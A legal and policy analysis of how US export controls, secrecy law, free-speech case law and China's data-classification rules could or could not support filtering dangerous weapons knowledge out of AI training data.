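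These lists name pathogens and chemicals precisely, specialists keep them up to date, and companies already employ people who understand them, all of which would help a legislator who wanted to restrict training data. But the lists control information about these items only while it is unpublished. For example, H5N1 influenza is on the list, but the answer to the benchmark question about mutations in the airborne virus is in scientific journals, so it is outside the EAR. Nearly all the web documents that *Deep Ignorance* removed are outside the EAR for the same reason. Filtering by export status instead would have removed almost nothing, and the model would have learned virology as usual.

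### One drawing, before and after publication

Suppose an engineer at an American contractor draws a bracket that holds the gyroscope in a guided missile. The drawing gives the alloy, dimensions and tolerances that keep the gyroscope steady during launch, and nobody outside the company has seen it. The missile is in Category IV of the Munitions List, the drawing is required to manufacture part of it, and drawings are listed in the definition of technical data. The tolerances aren't taught in schools and are much more detailed than a general description. The drawing is therefore technical data, and the contractor needs a licence before showing it to an engineer in Brazil or to a Brazilian engineer in Texas.

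Ten years later the missile is obsolete. The Defense Department approves the drawing for unlimited release, and a historian prints it in a book. The drawing is now in the public domain, so it is no longer technical data, and the contractor can send its original to Brazil without a licence. The drawing's legal status changed because it was approved for release and published, even though the bracket is as useful to a missile builder as it was before.

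Exporters have good reason to accept the exclusion of published information from export controls. Requiring a licence for information available in every library would stop nobody from getting it, and would make ordinary scientific publishing impossible. But the exclusion works badly for filtering training data, because a model learns the same thing from a technical drawing whether or not it has been published. A classifier also cannot determine from the drawing alone whether it is controlled, because that depends on information held elsewhere, in a release approval or a library catalogue.

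Now suppose a disgruntled employee posted the drawing on a public forum without approval. The employee has almost certainly broken the law, because foreigners can read the forum. It is less clear whether the drawing is now in the public domain. The ITAR's list of channels does not mention the internet, and its channel for release "in any form" requires government approval. But the University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* counts websites without access controls as sources of public-domain information. Just Security takes the narrower view that only the listed channels count, so information on a web page might count as public under the EAR but not under the ITAR. Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* (2026) warns that improper disclosure may itself be a violation. In 2015 the State Department proposed adding a sentence saying that unauthorized release does not put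 information in the public domain, but it never adopted the sentence. Under the current text, the narrower reading looks safer to rely on.

If the bracket belonged to a dual-use item, the leak would probably end control under the EAR. The drawing would count as published once it was on an open website, and the text does not require the person who posted it to have had permission. An official answer in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) supports this reading. A scientist asked whether it mattered that an Energy Department grant required clearance before publication. The answer was that it did not matter under the EAR, although publishing in breach of the grant could bring penalties under other laws.

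Web data therefore probably includes a small amount of leaked material that the ITAR still control, among an enormous amount that no export rule covers. A developer's crawler cannot tell them apart. Some leaked pages may carry a warning label, but a copied table of tolerances usually does not.

The government can keep a category of information controlled after publication by writing a special rule. The EAR do this for certain computer files that a 3D printer or automated machine tool can use directly to make a firearm or its frame or receiver. These files stay controlled even after someone posts them on the internet. The exception is narrow, and it works partly because a machine-ready gun file is easy to recognize. Constitutional protection for speech limits how far the government could extend the exception to ordinary text.

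### Training on controlled data

If an American developer lawfully obtains controlled missile drawings and trains a model on them, there is probably no export as long as US persons do the work on machines in the United States and only US persons can use the model. This is because the ITAR's licensing duty covers "disclosure of technical data by U.S. persons to foreign persons". Secrecy law would also apply if the drawings were classified, and the supplier's contract might forbid the training.

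Releasing controlled information to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export, which the law treats like sending the information abroad. Permanent residents count as US persons, but an engineer on an ordinary work visa does not. Friling Law lists access to a code repository and a video call about system design as possible deemed exports. An exemption lets universities share unclassified technical data with full-time foreign employees who live in the United States, unless those employees come from certain prohibited countries. AI companies have no equivalent exemption, although Just Security notes that foreign nationals make up a substantial part of their technical workforce.

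The model itself creates a related risk inside the company, because staff often use a new model before it has the safeguards meant for the public. A foreign researcher could ask it a question and receive controlled information. Just Security recommends the technology control plans that universities and defense contractors already use, which combine staff screening, access limits, audits and logs of who asked what. These measures would also help a regulator check a training run, but their purpose is to record who saw the data.

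Sending the drawings to a data centre abroad is normally an export, though it may not need a licence. The ITAR exempt technical data that a US person sends to US persons overseas, as long as only authorized people can access it and the sender takes precautions such as encryption and access controls. The exemption does not cover prohibited countries. So the location of the computers matters, but a developer can often comply by controlling who has access.

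Some datasets are controlled in their own right. Brockmann argues that raw general-purpose data seldom meets the "required" test, but that labelling and selecting data for a purpose can bring it closer, because those choices reflect the model's intended use. A set of radar recordings labelled to train a missile seeker is a likely candidate. Friling Law adds datasets that encode the performance limits of listed weapons or that come from simulations of controlled missions. A general web crawl fails the test because it is useful for almost any purpose and so isn't "required" for a particular one.

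Other rules depend on the purpose of a transfer rather than its content. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, BIS can require a licence for an otherwise uncontrolled AI model if BIS believes that someone might use the model to develop a missile. Under 2025 BIS guidance, summarized by the legal news site Mondaq, supplying chips may similarly require a licence if the buyer will train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in China. Such rules could stop a shipment to a weapons programme, but they don't help with a general-purpose model whose developer has no such purpose.

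### Whether a model's weights or answers are technical data

No court or agency seems to have settled whether a developer that releases a model, or lets foreign customers use it, also exports the drawings the model was trained on.

The case for controlling the weights rests on the broad definition of "defense article" in the Code of Federal Regulations, which includes "models, mockups or other items that reveal technical data" about things on the Munitions List. A file that produces the bracket's tolerances on request could fairly be said to reveal them, though the drafters were surely thinking of physical models. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) describes models as primarily a representation of their training data, and points to attacks that recover parts of that data from a model's predictions alone. Friling Law thinks weights may be controlled if they reflect the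 characteristics of a controlled system.

However, weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read as a drawing, and in a general-purpose model very few of them relate to brackets. Brockmann allows that a fully trained model could conceivably count as controlled technology, but argues that export controls cannot cover every widely applicable model without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. A small model fine-tuned on missile drawings seems much more likely to count than a large one whose training data included a few.

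The argument about chatbot answers is stronger. Just Security argues that the definition of technical data depends on what the information is for and doesn't mention who or what produced it, so a working schematic for a guidance system is technical data whether an engineer or a chatbot drew it. This seems right given the wording of both sets of regulations.

Just Security also reports some evidence that the problem is real. The Law Reform Institute worked with an expert who had previously analysed commodity jurisdiction cases for DDTC. It asked publicly available models from four leading US developers plain questions, without trying to trick the safeguards. Every model produced information that would likely qualify as technical data in at least one category of the Munitions List, though the Institute kept the categories secret. The test shows that models can give answers that look controlled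 to an expert, but it did not measure how often they do. Nobody built anything to check whether the answers were correct, and an answer with the wrong tolerances might not help anyone build a part.

Just Security concludes that if a closed model's answers are controlled, the exporter is the company that developed and deployed the model, because that company decides who gets access and what safeguards apply. The user is the recipient and so cannot be the exporter. Civil liability in export law is strict, so the company could be liable even if a user tricked the model into answering.

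Just Security gives three replies to the defence that a model learned everything from public sources. First, a model can combine scattered facts into something that no source contained. Second, some training data may be public enough for the EAR but not for the ITAR's definition of public domain. Third, a chatbot's reply to one user is a private message, so its answers are not published just because anyone may use it. The third reply is weaker than it looks, because repeating a published fact in private does not make it controlled. The first is more serious. It is a form of the compilation problem, in which individually harmless items may be sensitive when gathered together, and the definition of technical data has no test for how much gathering is too much.

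The combining argument makes export law less likely to push developers to filter their training data. Under this argument, a company could remove every controlled document and still be liable because its model worked out a controlled answer from textbooks and journals. To reduce that risk by filtering, the company would have to guess which public documents to remove, though no export rule covers them, so blocking the answers would usually be cheaper.

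In a 2025 article, Just Security found no authoritative guidance from DDTC or BIS on model outputs. Commerce has since acted on models, most directly in June 2026, when it told Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreign persons access to two named models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). That order gives other developers no guidance on which answers or training documents would count as controlled information.

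### Counting people instead of judging content

A newer US rule requires little of this interpretation. The Justice Department's bulk sensitive data rule (28 CFR Part 202), in force since April 2025, restricts deals that would give large collections of data about Americans to China, Russia and four other "countries of concern", or to people and companies tied to them. Its thresholds are set by the number of people whose data is involved over twelve months, and they vary with the kind of data.

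| Data about US persons | Rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Certain other molecular data, such as data on proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked personal identifiers, such as names with device numbers | 100,000 people |

A program can apply most of this table by recognizing types of data, such as health records, and counting the people they cover. Two programs would usually get the same answer. The thresholds also deal with compilation directly, because genomic data becomes a national security matter only when it covers more than 100 people. Removing names doesn't exempt a company, since the rule also covers anonymized and encrypted data.

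The rule also comes closer than the ITAR to treating a model as something that can contain its training data. Khlaaf and colleagues complained in 2024 that the executive order behind the rule did not cover AI models. The Justice Department's final text includes an example of a chatbot that was trained on bulk health data and can reproduce it when prompted. If the chatbot's American developer knowingly sells a parent company in a country of concern access to the chatbot, that counts as a prohibited sale of the data. The example covers only data that the model can reproduce, not whatever else the model learned from it.

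Like the export rules, this rule controls transfer. An American company may train on ten million health records in its own data centre without triggering it, as long as nobody from a country of concern gets access. The rule also exempts data that is lawfully available to the public in widely distributed media. It is clear because it counts people, but that approach would be hard to copy for weapons knowledge, which has no equivalent unit. A single methods section that supplies a missing step could add more to what a model can do than a thousand virology papers.

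## When the law can restrict information that is already public

US export law restricts almost no published text, but a few other laws restrict even information that private people work out for themselves. In one case, a court applied such a law to facts that had been on open library shelves for years. All of these laws are narrow, mainly because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech and of the press.

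### Secret from the moment it exists

The law protects nuclear weapons information automatically, whereas most other government secrets are protected only after an official decides that a document is sensitive and marks it. According to *Security Classification of Information* (Quist, 2002), the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a civilian commission in charge of atomic energy but kept the wartime bomb project's comprehensive controls on information. The Act calls the protected information Restricted Data, which the 1954 version defines as "all data concerning" three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium); and the use of that material to produce energy.

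The restriction does not depend on who created the data. Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, points out that under the government's theory nobody has to show that an official ever classified the information or that anyone leaked it. The information only has to meet the statute's definition, and the person who publishes it has to have the knowledge the statute requires. On this reading, a bomb design is restricted even if a physicist worked it out from textbooks.

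Read literally, the third subject in the definition of Restricted Data would cover a student's notes on how a nuclear power station works. The category is much smaller in practice because the government has declassified a great deal. *42 U.S.C. § 2162* also requires regular reviews to find data that the government can release "without undue risk to the common defense and security". A filter for Restricted Data would therefore have to account for what the government has released as well as what each document is about. The guides that record this are often classified, so a developer would need official help, as Anthropic had when it built a classifier for nuclear conversations.

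The definition of Restricted Data is the closest thing in US law to the definition a training-data gate needs, because it depends on the subject of the information, regardless of who wrote it. But the legal duty still concerns transferring the data. The main offence is communicating Restricted Data with reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. A separate offence covers acquiring the data, but only with intent to bring about either result. A developer whose crawler picked up a bomb diagram by accident would have no such intent.

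Enforcement against private authors is also slow by design. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Privately generated restricted data* has required the Energy Secretary or Deputy Secretary to make each decision to classify private work personally and in writing, and to publish a notice of it. This procedure might work if it only has to cover a few manuscripts a decade.

### The hydrogen bomb article

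In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for the political magazine The Progressive that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. An editor sent a copy to the Energy Department and asked it to check the technical details. The department replied that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine said it would publish anyway, and on 8 March the government sued.

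The government was asking for a prior restraint, an order that stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. Eight years earlier, in 1971, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War.

Judge Robert Warren's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, records the magazine's defence that any diligent seeker could find everything in the article. The government replied that some of the information had never appeared in print, and that even public facts could become restricted once somebody had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" them. The second argument is the compilation problem, which was first applied to chatbots some forty years later.

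Warren relied mostly on the first reply. He found concepts in the article that he could not find in the public literature, and the physicist Hans Bethe made a similar sworn statement. He also gave some weight to the second reply, writing that even where the facts were public, the author had needed expertise to pick out the relevant ones and guess correctly. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes a large industry, but thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work. He weighed the risk of infringing the magazine's rights if he wrongly ruled for the government against the risk of "thermonuclear annihilation for us all" if he wrongly ruled for the magazine. He issued the injunction on 26 March.

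Warren's reasoning fits language models fairly well, because much of what a capable model could add to a weapons project is this kind of selecting and guessing. But Warren was judging a single manuscript, and he had read affidavits from distinguished scientists on both sides. He noted that "wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals" held opposite opinions about it, so people who label training examples may also disagree about what to restrict.

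In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the secret was already public. Two government weapons reports had been on the public shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library for several years, and the government agreed that one of them revealed all three concepts it had called the essential secret of the bomb. Warren refused in a second *United States v. Progressive, Inc* ruling (1979). Officials had declassified the reports by mistake and removed them once they noticed, and he held that this mistake had not put the reports in the public domain. He cited an earlier appeal ruling that classified information stays out of the public domain until the government officially discloses it. He also discounted newspaper and magazine articles that touched on the concepts, because he considered them speculative.

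A gate would need roughly this rule for leaked material on the web. The export regulations have the opposite rule for dual-use technology, where publication ends control. The rule did not help the government for long. In September 1979 another Wisconsin newspaper, the Press Connection, printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government gave up, and The Progressive ran the article that November, according to the Free Speech Center's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The ban had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*.

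No higher court reviewed Warren's decision, so it does not bind other courts. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how US courts might treat limits on dangerous AI, calls it the only case in which a court directly addressed information that is secret from the moment it is created. Congress has left the statute in place, but it is unclear whether the Supreme Court would enforce it against a private author who used only public sources.

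### Patents, plant designs and bomb-making manuals

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also covers private work, but only after the inventor has applied for a patent, so it doesn't apply to a scientist who publishes a paper without applying for one. If a defence agency advises that publication would harm national security, the Patent Office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts a year, and the office can renew it. The inventor may claim compensation, and can go to prison for disobeying. Several thousand orders are in force at any time, many of them on work the government paid for.

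In 1978 officials imposed secrecy orders on two privately invented cipher devices, then withdrew both after the inventors complained publicly. The House Committee on Government Operations later examined invention secrecy, public cryptography and Restricted Data in a single report.

A lesser category, unclassified controlled nuclear information, dates from 1981. It covers certain designs of nuclear facilities, the security measures that protect them, and some weapons information that the government has declassified. Officials may restrict such information if its release could significantly raise the risk of sabotage, theft of nuclear material or illegal bomb-making. A legislator might like this model because it protects facts that are sensitive but not secret. But the Energy Department's regulations apply only to government information, so they don't cover a university chemist's own work.

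One federal statute applies even to published facts. Since 1999 it has been a crime to teach people how to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction, or to distribute information on the subject, with the intent that someone use it in a violent federal crime. With that intent, even handing over a photocopy from a public library can be an offence. The intent requirement excludes chemistry teachers and would also exclude almost every AI developer.

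### The airborne influenza papers

In a brief to Judge Warren, the Federation of American Scientists suggested that recombinant DNA might one day produce a similar conflict between safety and publication. Influenza research produced one in 2011. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had each made a form of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. The teams submitted papers to Science and Nature.

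In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the findings without the details that would let others repeat the work. The board had no power to enforce this recommendation. Its plan also depended on getting the missing details to scientists who needed them, and officials never settled on how to choose those scientists. US export law made selective sharing difficult, because export controls do not cover research intended for publication but may cover details that are withheld from publication and shared only with selected people.

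The board reconsidered in March 2012, after seeing revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and twelve to six for full publication of Fouchier's. Both were in print by the end of June.

The Dutch government did have a legal power, under the European Union's export rules on dual-use technology. It told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript to Science, an American journal. He applied under protest and received one in April 2012. Erasmus then challenged the requirement in court. In 2013 a court in Haarlem sided with the government, holding that the research had a practical aim and so fell outside the exception for basic scientific research. In 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam set that judgment aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the licence had been necessary.

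An export licence requirement of this kind can delay a manuscript for weeks or months, or block it permanently if the government refuses the licence, but it has no effect on a paper that is already in print. The mutations that the board wanted to withhold are now in two of the world's most widely read journals. A gate that based its list on such licensing decisions would have let both papers through.

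### Licences for publishing code

A statute that required developers to get approval before training on certain documents would be a licensing scheme. Courts treat a requirement to get a licence before speaking as a form of prior restraint, though they do not always strike it down. According to Mark and Scher, courts expect clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a judge, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

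The best-known test of such a scheme came in the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The export rules of the time classed encryption software as a munition, so he needed a licence to post it online. A federal trial court held in 1996 that his source code was speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed and held that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so the case set no binding precedent.

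Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had a similar problem with a textbook. Officials told him he could export a printed chapter containing encryption code without a licence, but would need one to export the same chapter electronically. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The rules had changed by then in this case too, and the court sent the case back without deciding whether the old rules were lawful.

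The dispute over 3D-printed guns began in 2013, when the State Department ordered a Texas company, Defense Distributed, to take down files for making a plastic pistol. The company sued, but a trial court declined to suspend the order, and the Fifth Circuit upheld that refusal in 2016 without ruling on the speech claim. It reasoned that files released abroad could never be recovered, while the delay to the company would be temporary. In 2018 the government settled and agreed to allow publication, but several states sued and a court in Seattle blocked the change. The Commerce Department took over regulation of most of these files in 2020 under its special rule for machine-ready gun files, though copies had been circulating online throughout the dispute.

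In these cases the government did better when the text would operate a machine than when people would read it. The Second Circuit went furthest in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), where it declined to treat as speech a trading program whose customers were meant to follow its orders mechanically. A lawyer defending a gate would want to argue that training data belongs in the same class because a company feeds it to a machine.

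### Whether training on a document is speech

On that view, a ban on training regulates conduct. The H5N1 papers remain available, and anyone, including a developer's staff, may read, reprint and discuss them. The law forbids only training on them, which is a step in an industrial process. Mark and Scher give this view some support. They argue that weights are probably not protected speech, because weights are instructions to a machine and nobody uses them to exchange ideas. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and read *Bernstein* as denying it protection. (The 1999 opinion left that question open, since Snuffle was in source code.) But they think that training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, probably are protected.

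Two other works reach a similar result by focusing on model outputs. In *Intentionally Unintentional*, Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue that a model has no intentions, so its output is not speech and users have no speech right to receive it. Salib (2024), a law professor who also advises the Center for AI Safety, concludes that outputs are not protected speech. He compares rules on outputs to rules on tools for speaking, such as loudspeakers, and courts review those rules more leniently.

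The opposing argument starts from the fact that people build language models to produce language. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) relies on two lines of Supreme Court cases. One protects the right to receive information whatever its source. The other protects editorial control, which the Court discussed in a 2024 case about how social media companies arrange their feeds. Barthold extends this protection to a developer's choice of training data. The analogy is imperfect because an editor knows what is in the newspaper, while no developer has read its whole web crawl. It fits better where a developer has deliberately chosen a set of virology papers, which is the kind of choice a gate would override.

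An older case, *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), is more difficult for the gate's defenders. Vermont had barred drug companies from using pharmacy records to market their products to doctors without the doctors' consent. The state argued that it was regulating access to a commodity, not speech. The Supreme Court held instead that creating and sharing information is speech, and that a state burdens it by controlling who may use which facts for what purpose. A training ban would also restrict one use of facts that remain available for others. But the case does not settle whether a gate would be lawful, because Vermont targeted marketers and their message, whereas a gate would target a physical danger.

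Copyright law already limits what people may do with published works, but it offers only partial support for restricting dangerous knowledge. In June 2025 a federal judge in California held that Anthropic's training on books it had lawfully bought was fair use, comparing it to a person reading to learn to write. That ruling concerned copyright, not the Constitution. When the Supreme Court has defended copyright against free-speech challenges, it has pointed out that copyright leaves facts and ideas free for everyone, whereas restrictions on dangerous knowledge would apply to facts.

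So far the courts have avoided deciding whether a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot over her son's suicide. In May 2025 the judge was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output is speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech advocacy group FIRE, attributes that conclusion to a cursory analysis. But the judge also allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive the output, as Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* reports. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* calls the ruling a "punt". OpenAI has since raised a First Amendment defense in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes the plaintiff's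 reply.

The closest thing to a ruling on training data is about disclosure. A California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish summaries of their datasets covering twelve topics, including any "cleaning, processing, or other modification" and its purpose. Elon Musk's xAI asked a federal court to block the law. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused, in an opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). Because the summaries help customers compare products, he treated them as commercial speech, which gets less First Amendment protection. A customer might reasonably want to know, for example, whether a model was trained on medical data.

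Bernal also observed that nothing in the statute showed "any plan to regulate or censor models based on the datasets" behind them. A gate would be such a plan, so California's early win would not apply to it. That win may not last either, because Bernal saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would prevail later. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI argued its appeal on 18 November 2026 and that the Ninth Circuit had published no decision ten days later.

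The appeal matters even for a law that only required developers to report on their filtering. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments. The Ninth Circuit has blocked a California law that made online services report on the risk of children seeing harmful content, because companies had to give opinions about what was harmful. By the same logic, a state could more safely ask a developer how many documents a named filter removed than ask it to list the hazardous ones.

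If a court decided that choosing training data is protected, a gate would probably face strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law to pass, because it selects documents by their content. The government would have to show that the gate serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Preventing a pandemic is surely a compelling interest. Mark and Scher point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban even peaceful legal training for terrorist groups without proof that an attack was imminent.

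Both sides could use the filtering experiments as evidence about whether the rule is properly tailored. A developer's lawyer would argue that a word list like the one in *Deep Ignorance* is too broad because it catches so many harmless documents, and that the rule is also too narrow because the papers stay online and anyone can paste them into a filtered model. The government could answer that the filtered models resist retraining and that token filtering can spare harmless text. It is hard to predict how a judge would weigh these points.

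Under current case law, a ban on training general-purpose chatbots on published papers looks likely to face at least serious constitutional review, and a court could well strike down a broad ban. The government's position is stronger for unpublished material, and perhaps for specialized models that produce protein sequences instead of prose. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites free expression among its reasons for caution and proposes controls only on a narrow range of newly created biological data.

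## How China sorts data into general, important and core

Chinese data law grades data by the harm that could follow if someone leaked or misused it, which is closer to what a training-data gate needs than the product lists of US export law. Article 21 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, requires the state to protect data according to its importance to economic and social development and the danger to national security, the public interest or private rights if someone alters, destroys, leaks, or illegally obtains or uses it.

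China's Data Security Law creates two special tiers, important data and core data. Everything else is general data. Ministries and regions must draw up catalogs of important data and give that data extra protection. Core data is the higher tier. *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), a translation by Stanford University's DigiChina project, describes it as data that bears on national security, major public interests, key matters of public livelihood or the "lifelines of the national economy". The law defines data as any record of information, secret or not, and "handling" data includes using and processing it, so training a model on data counts as handling it.

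The law does not define important data. Companies had no settled national method for recognizing it until March 2024, when the authorities published the standard GB/T 43697-2024. It took effect that October and is recommended rather than compulsory, as the "T" indicates. The standard defines important data as data that belongs to a specific field, group or region, or reaches a certain precision and scale, and whose leak, alteration or destruction may directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability, or public health and safety. Data that affects only one organization or individual citizens does not normally qualify. This definition comes from CISTEC's *中国の推奨性国家標準《データ安全技術―データの分類と等級区分の規則》と重要データ識別ガイドラインについて* (2024), a Japanese translation of the standard's main rules by a trade-control centre in Tokyo.

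### Grading a dataset step by step

The company first decides what to grade. This may be a single database field, a whole dataset, data combined from several industries, or derived data, which is produced by statistics, data mining, aggregation or removing names.

It then describes the data by a set of factors. Huld's *China Releases Technical Standards Guiding the Classification of “Important” Data* separates the factors that call for judgment (field, group, region and importance) from those that can be measured (precision, scale and coverage). Depth, which mostly concerns derived data, is how much the data reveals beyond what is immediately visible.

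Next comes the question of who would be harmed, and how badly, if someone leaked, altered, destroyed, or illegally obtained, used or shared the data. The standard has three degrees of harm, and the answer fixes the tier:

| Who or what would suffer | Particularly serious harm | Serious harm | General harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Core | Core | Important |
| Economic operation | Core | Important | General |
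| Social order | Core | Important | General |
| Public interest | Core | Important | General |
| An organization's or individual's interests | General | General | General |

Data that could do several kinds of harm gets the highest classification that any of them warrants. If a leak would ruin a company and do general harm to national security, the data is important because of the harm to national security alone. Sector regulators can also classify data as important or core through their own assessment.

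The classification of data depends on which word is chosen to describe the harm, and the words are hard to apply. Global Law Office's *《金融信息服务数据分类分级指南（征求意见稿）》中的附表及附录* reproduces tables from a draft guide for financial information services that is meant to define them. The definitions for economic harm are fairly clear. For example, serious harm reaches one or more cities, and particularly serious harm reaches one or more provinces. But for national security, general harm "threatens" political, military, economic or technological security, and serious harm "seriously threatens" it. Two graders could easily disagree about whether a threat is serious, and that judgment would decide whether the data is important or core.

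### Why a collection can outrank its contents

The standard addresses the compilation problem, which US secrecy law also recognizes, by grading data partly on its size and combination. Huld explains that a grader must consider the effect of combining data from several fields, groups or regions, as well as the grade of each piece. One customs declaration shows what one company imported on one day, but Beijing's export list for logistics data treats declarations as important once they cover more than 10,000 companies or 100,000 shipments in a year and could reveal how a strategic industry is doing.

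Derived data can be graded higher than its source for a similar reason. A thousand laboratory readings may mean little to an outsider, while a one-page table calculated from them shows which experiment worked. The table is much smaller but has more depth. Processing can also reduce the danger, as when a hospital removes patients' names, so the grader has to assess the derived data separately.

These rules suit a filing system better than a pretraining filter. A filter scores one document at a time, so it would not classify any of the thousand readings as important. Applying the highest-result rule to a mixed training set could be worse, because one important document might make the whole set count as important. That is a sensible way to decide how securely to store the set, but it doesn't help an engineer choose what to remove.

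### What the guide to important data covers

Annex G of the standard lists factors for recognizing important data. The drafters had planned a separate standard on the subject and circulated three drafts of it in 2022, but they never published a final version. The annex first requires that the data meet the harm test, and after that a single factor is enough. CISTEC's full translation includes these factors, which come closest to dangerous capabilities:

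| Subject | Data covered | Examples in the annex |
|---|---|---|
| Military use | Data that others could use to attack China, or that reflects its reserves or fighting capacity | Maps above a certain accuracy; stocks of strategic materials |
| Export-controlled items | Data related to items under Chinese export control | Design principles, production methods, source code, test data |
| Cyberattack | Data usable for attacks on key targets | Unpublished attack methods and major vulnerabilities |
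| Nuclear | Data on nuclear materials, facilities and activities, or usable for sabotage | Design drawings and operating data of nuclear power plants |
| Biology | Data on biotechnology, genetics, epidemics or laboratory safety, or usable to make biological weapons | Basic research on microbes' drug resistance |
| Health | Data on a population's health or on the spread and control of disease | Disease-control records; trials of particular drugs |
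| AI | Other data that may affect AI security | None |

The biology entry comes closest to the purpose of a gate on AI training data, because it names the making of biological weapons and bioterrorism. The nuclear entry would certainly cover the blueprints of a Chinese reactor, but it seems written to protect that reactor from saboteurs rather than to stop anyone from learning bomb physics. Chemical weapons have no entry of their own and would have to fall under export control or the catch-all at the end.

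Linklaters' *China*, a law firm's note on the standard, reports that the annex's reference to AI security was not in a version leaked in 2023. The annex does not explain the term. It could mean protecting a model from people who tamper with its training data, which is a different problem from keeping weapons knowledge out of the model.

The annex is also unclear about whether published information can be important data. The cyberattack entry refers to unpublished attack methods, and several others, on subjects from soil surveys to the deep sea, also mention undisclosed data. The nuclear and biology entries have no such limit. By the wording alone, a published paper on making influenza more transmissible could be important data. But such a paper cannot be leaked, because it is already public, and it is hard to see how reading it would be illegal use. A Chinese regulator would probably treat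 it as general data, though the text, unlike the US exclusion, does not require that result.

### How data gets into a catalog

Annex G is a guide to recognizing important data. The actual lists are the catalogs required by Article 21, which officials and companies make together. The State Council's *Regulation on Network Data Security Management* (2024), in force since January 2025, requires companies to identify their important data and declare it. If the authorities confirm the declaration, they must notify the company or publish the result.

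A company first inventories its data. It grades the data by its industry's rules, or by the national standard if its industry has none, then submits the resulting list and updates it as the data changes. The most detailed public account of the government's role is in the Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境负面清单管理办法（试行）*, the city's rules for its free-trade zone, posted in May 2026. Sector regulators set criteria for recognizing important data, the city compiles a catalog, and officials file it with the national office that coordinates data security.

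Under the same rules, Beijing's officials are to prefer a sector's own criteria, including any that the regulator has issued only within the sector. Some of the criteria for important data are therefore not public, so an outsider could not check a filter against them.

By late 2026, published guidance covered only some fields. Beijing's rules cite identification guides for industry and telecommunications, both from 2024, and a 2026 guideline on exporting car data. The guide for agriculture, *农业农村数据分类分级指南*, was still out for comment in June 2026, and the one for financial information services was a draft at the start of the year. The health guide, *健康医疗信息 重要数据识别和管理指南* (2024), is a Guangdong association's standard, not an official catalog. Beijing's rules cite no published guide for biosafety, civil nuclear facilities, the defence industry or AI services. For these fields, which matter most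 to a gate, the public has no catalog, only a sentence or two of criteria written by the city, such as "data related to virus research or biological laboratories".

Publishing a precise list of dangerous datasets would show thieves where to look. But a statute that fined developers for training on data in an unpublished catalog would need to give them a way to check whether a dataset is listed.

### The 2024 export rule and the free-trade-zone lists

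The vague definition caused the most trouble for companies sending data abroad, because exporting important data requires a government security assessment. In 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, said that a company deciding whether to apply for the assessment need not treat its data as important unless an authority has notified it that the data is important or published it as such. Companies must still identify and declare their important data.

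This rule makes the definition much easier to apply, since a company can look for a notice instead of arguing about degrees of harm. It also shrinks the category, because a dangerous dataset that nobody has reported or catalogued is treated as ordinary data at the border. A gate on AI training data with the same default would exclude only what officials had already found.

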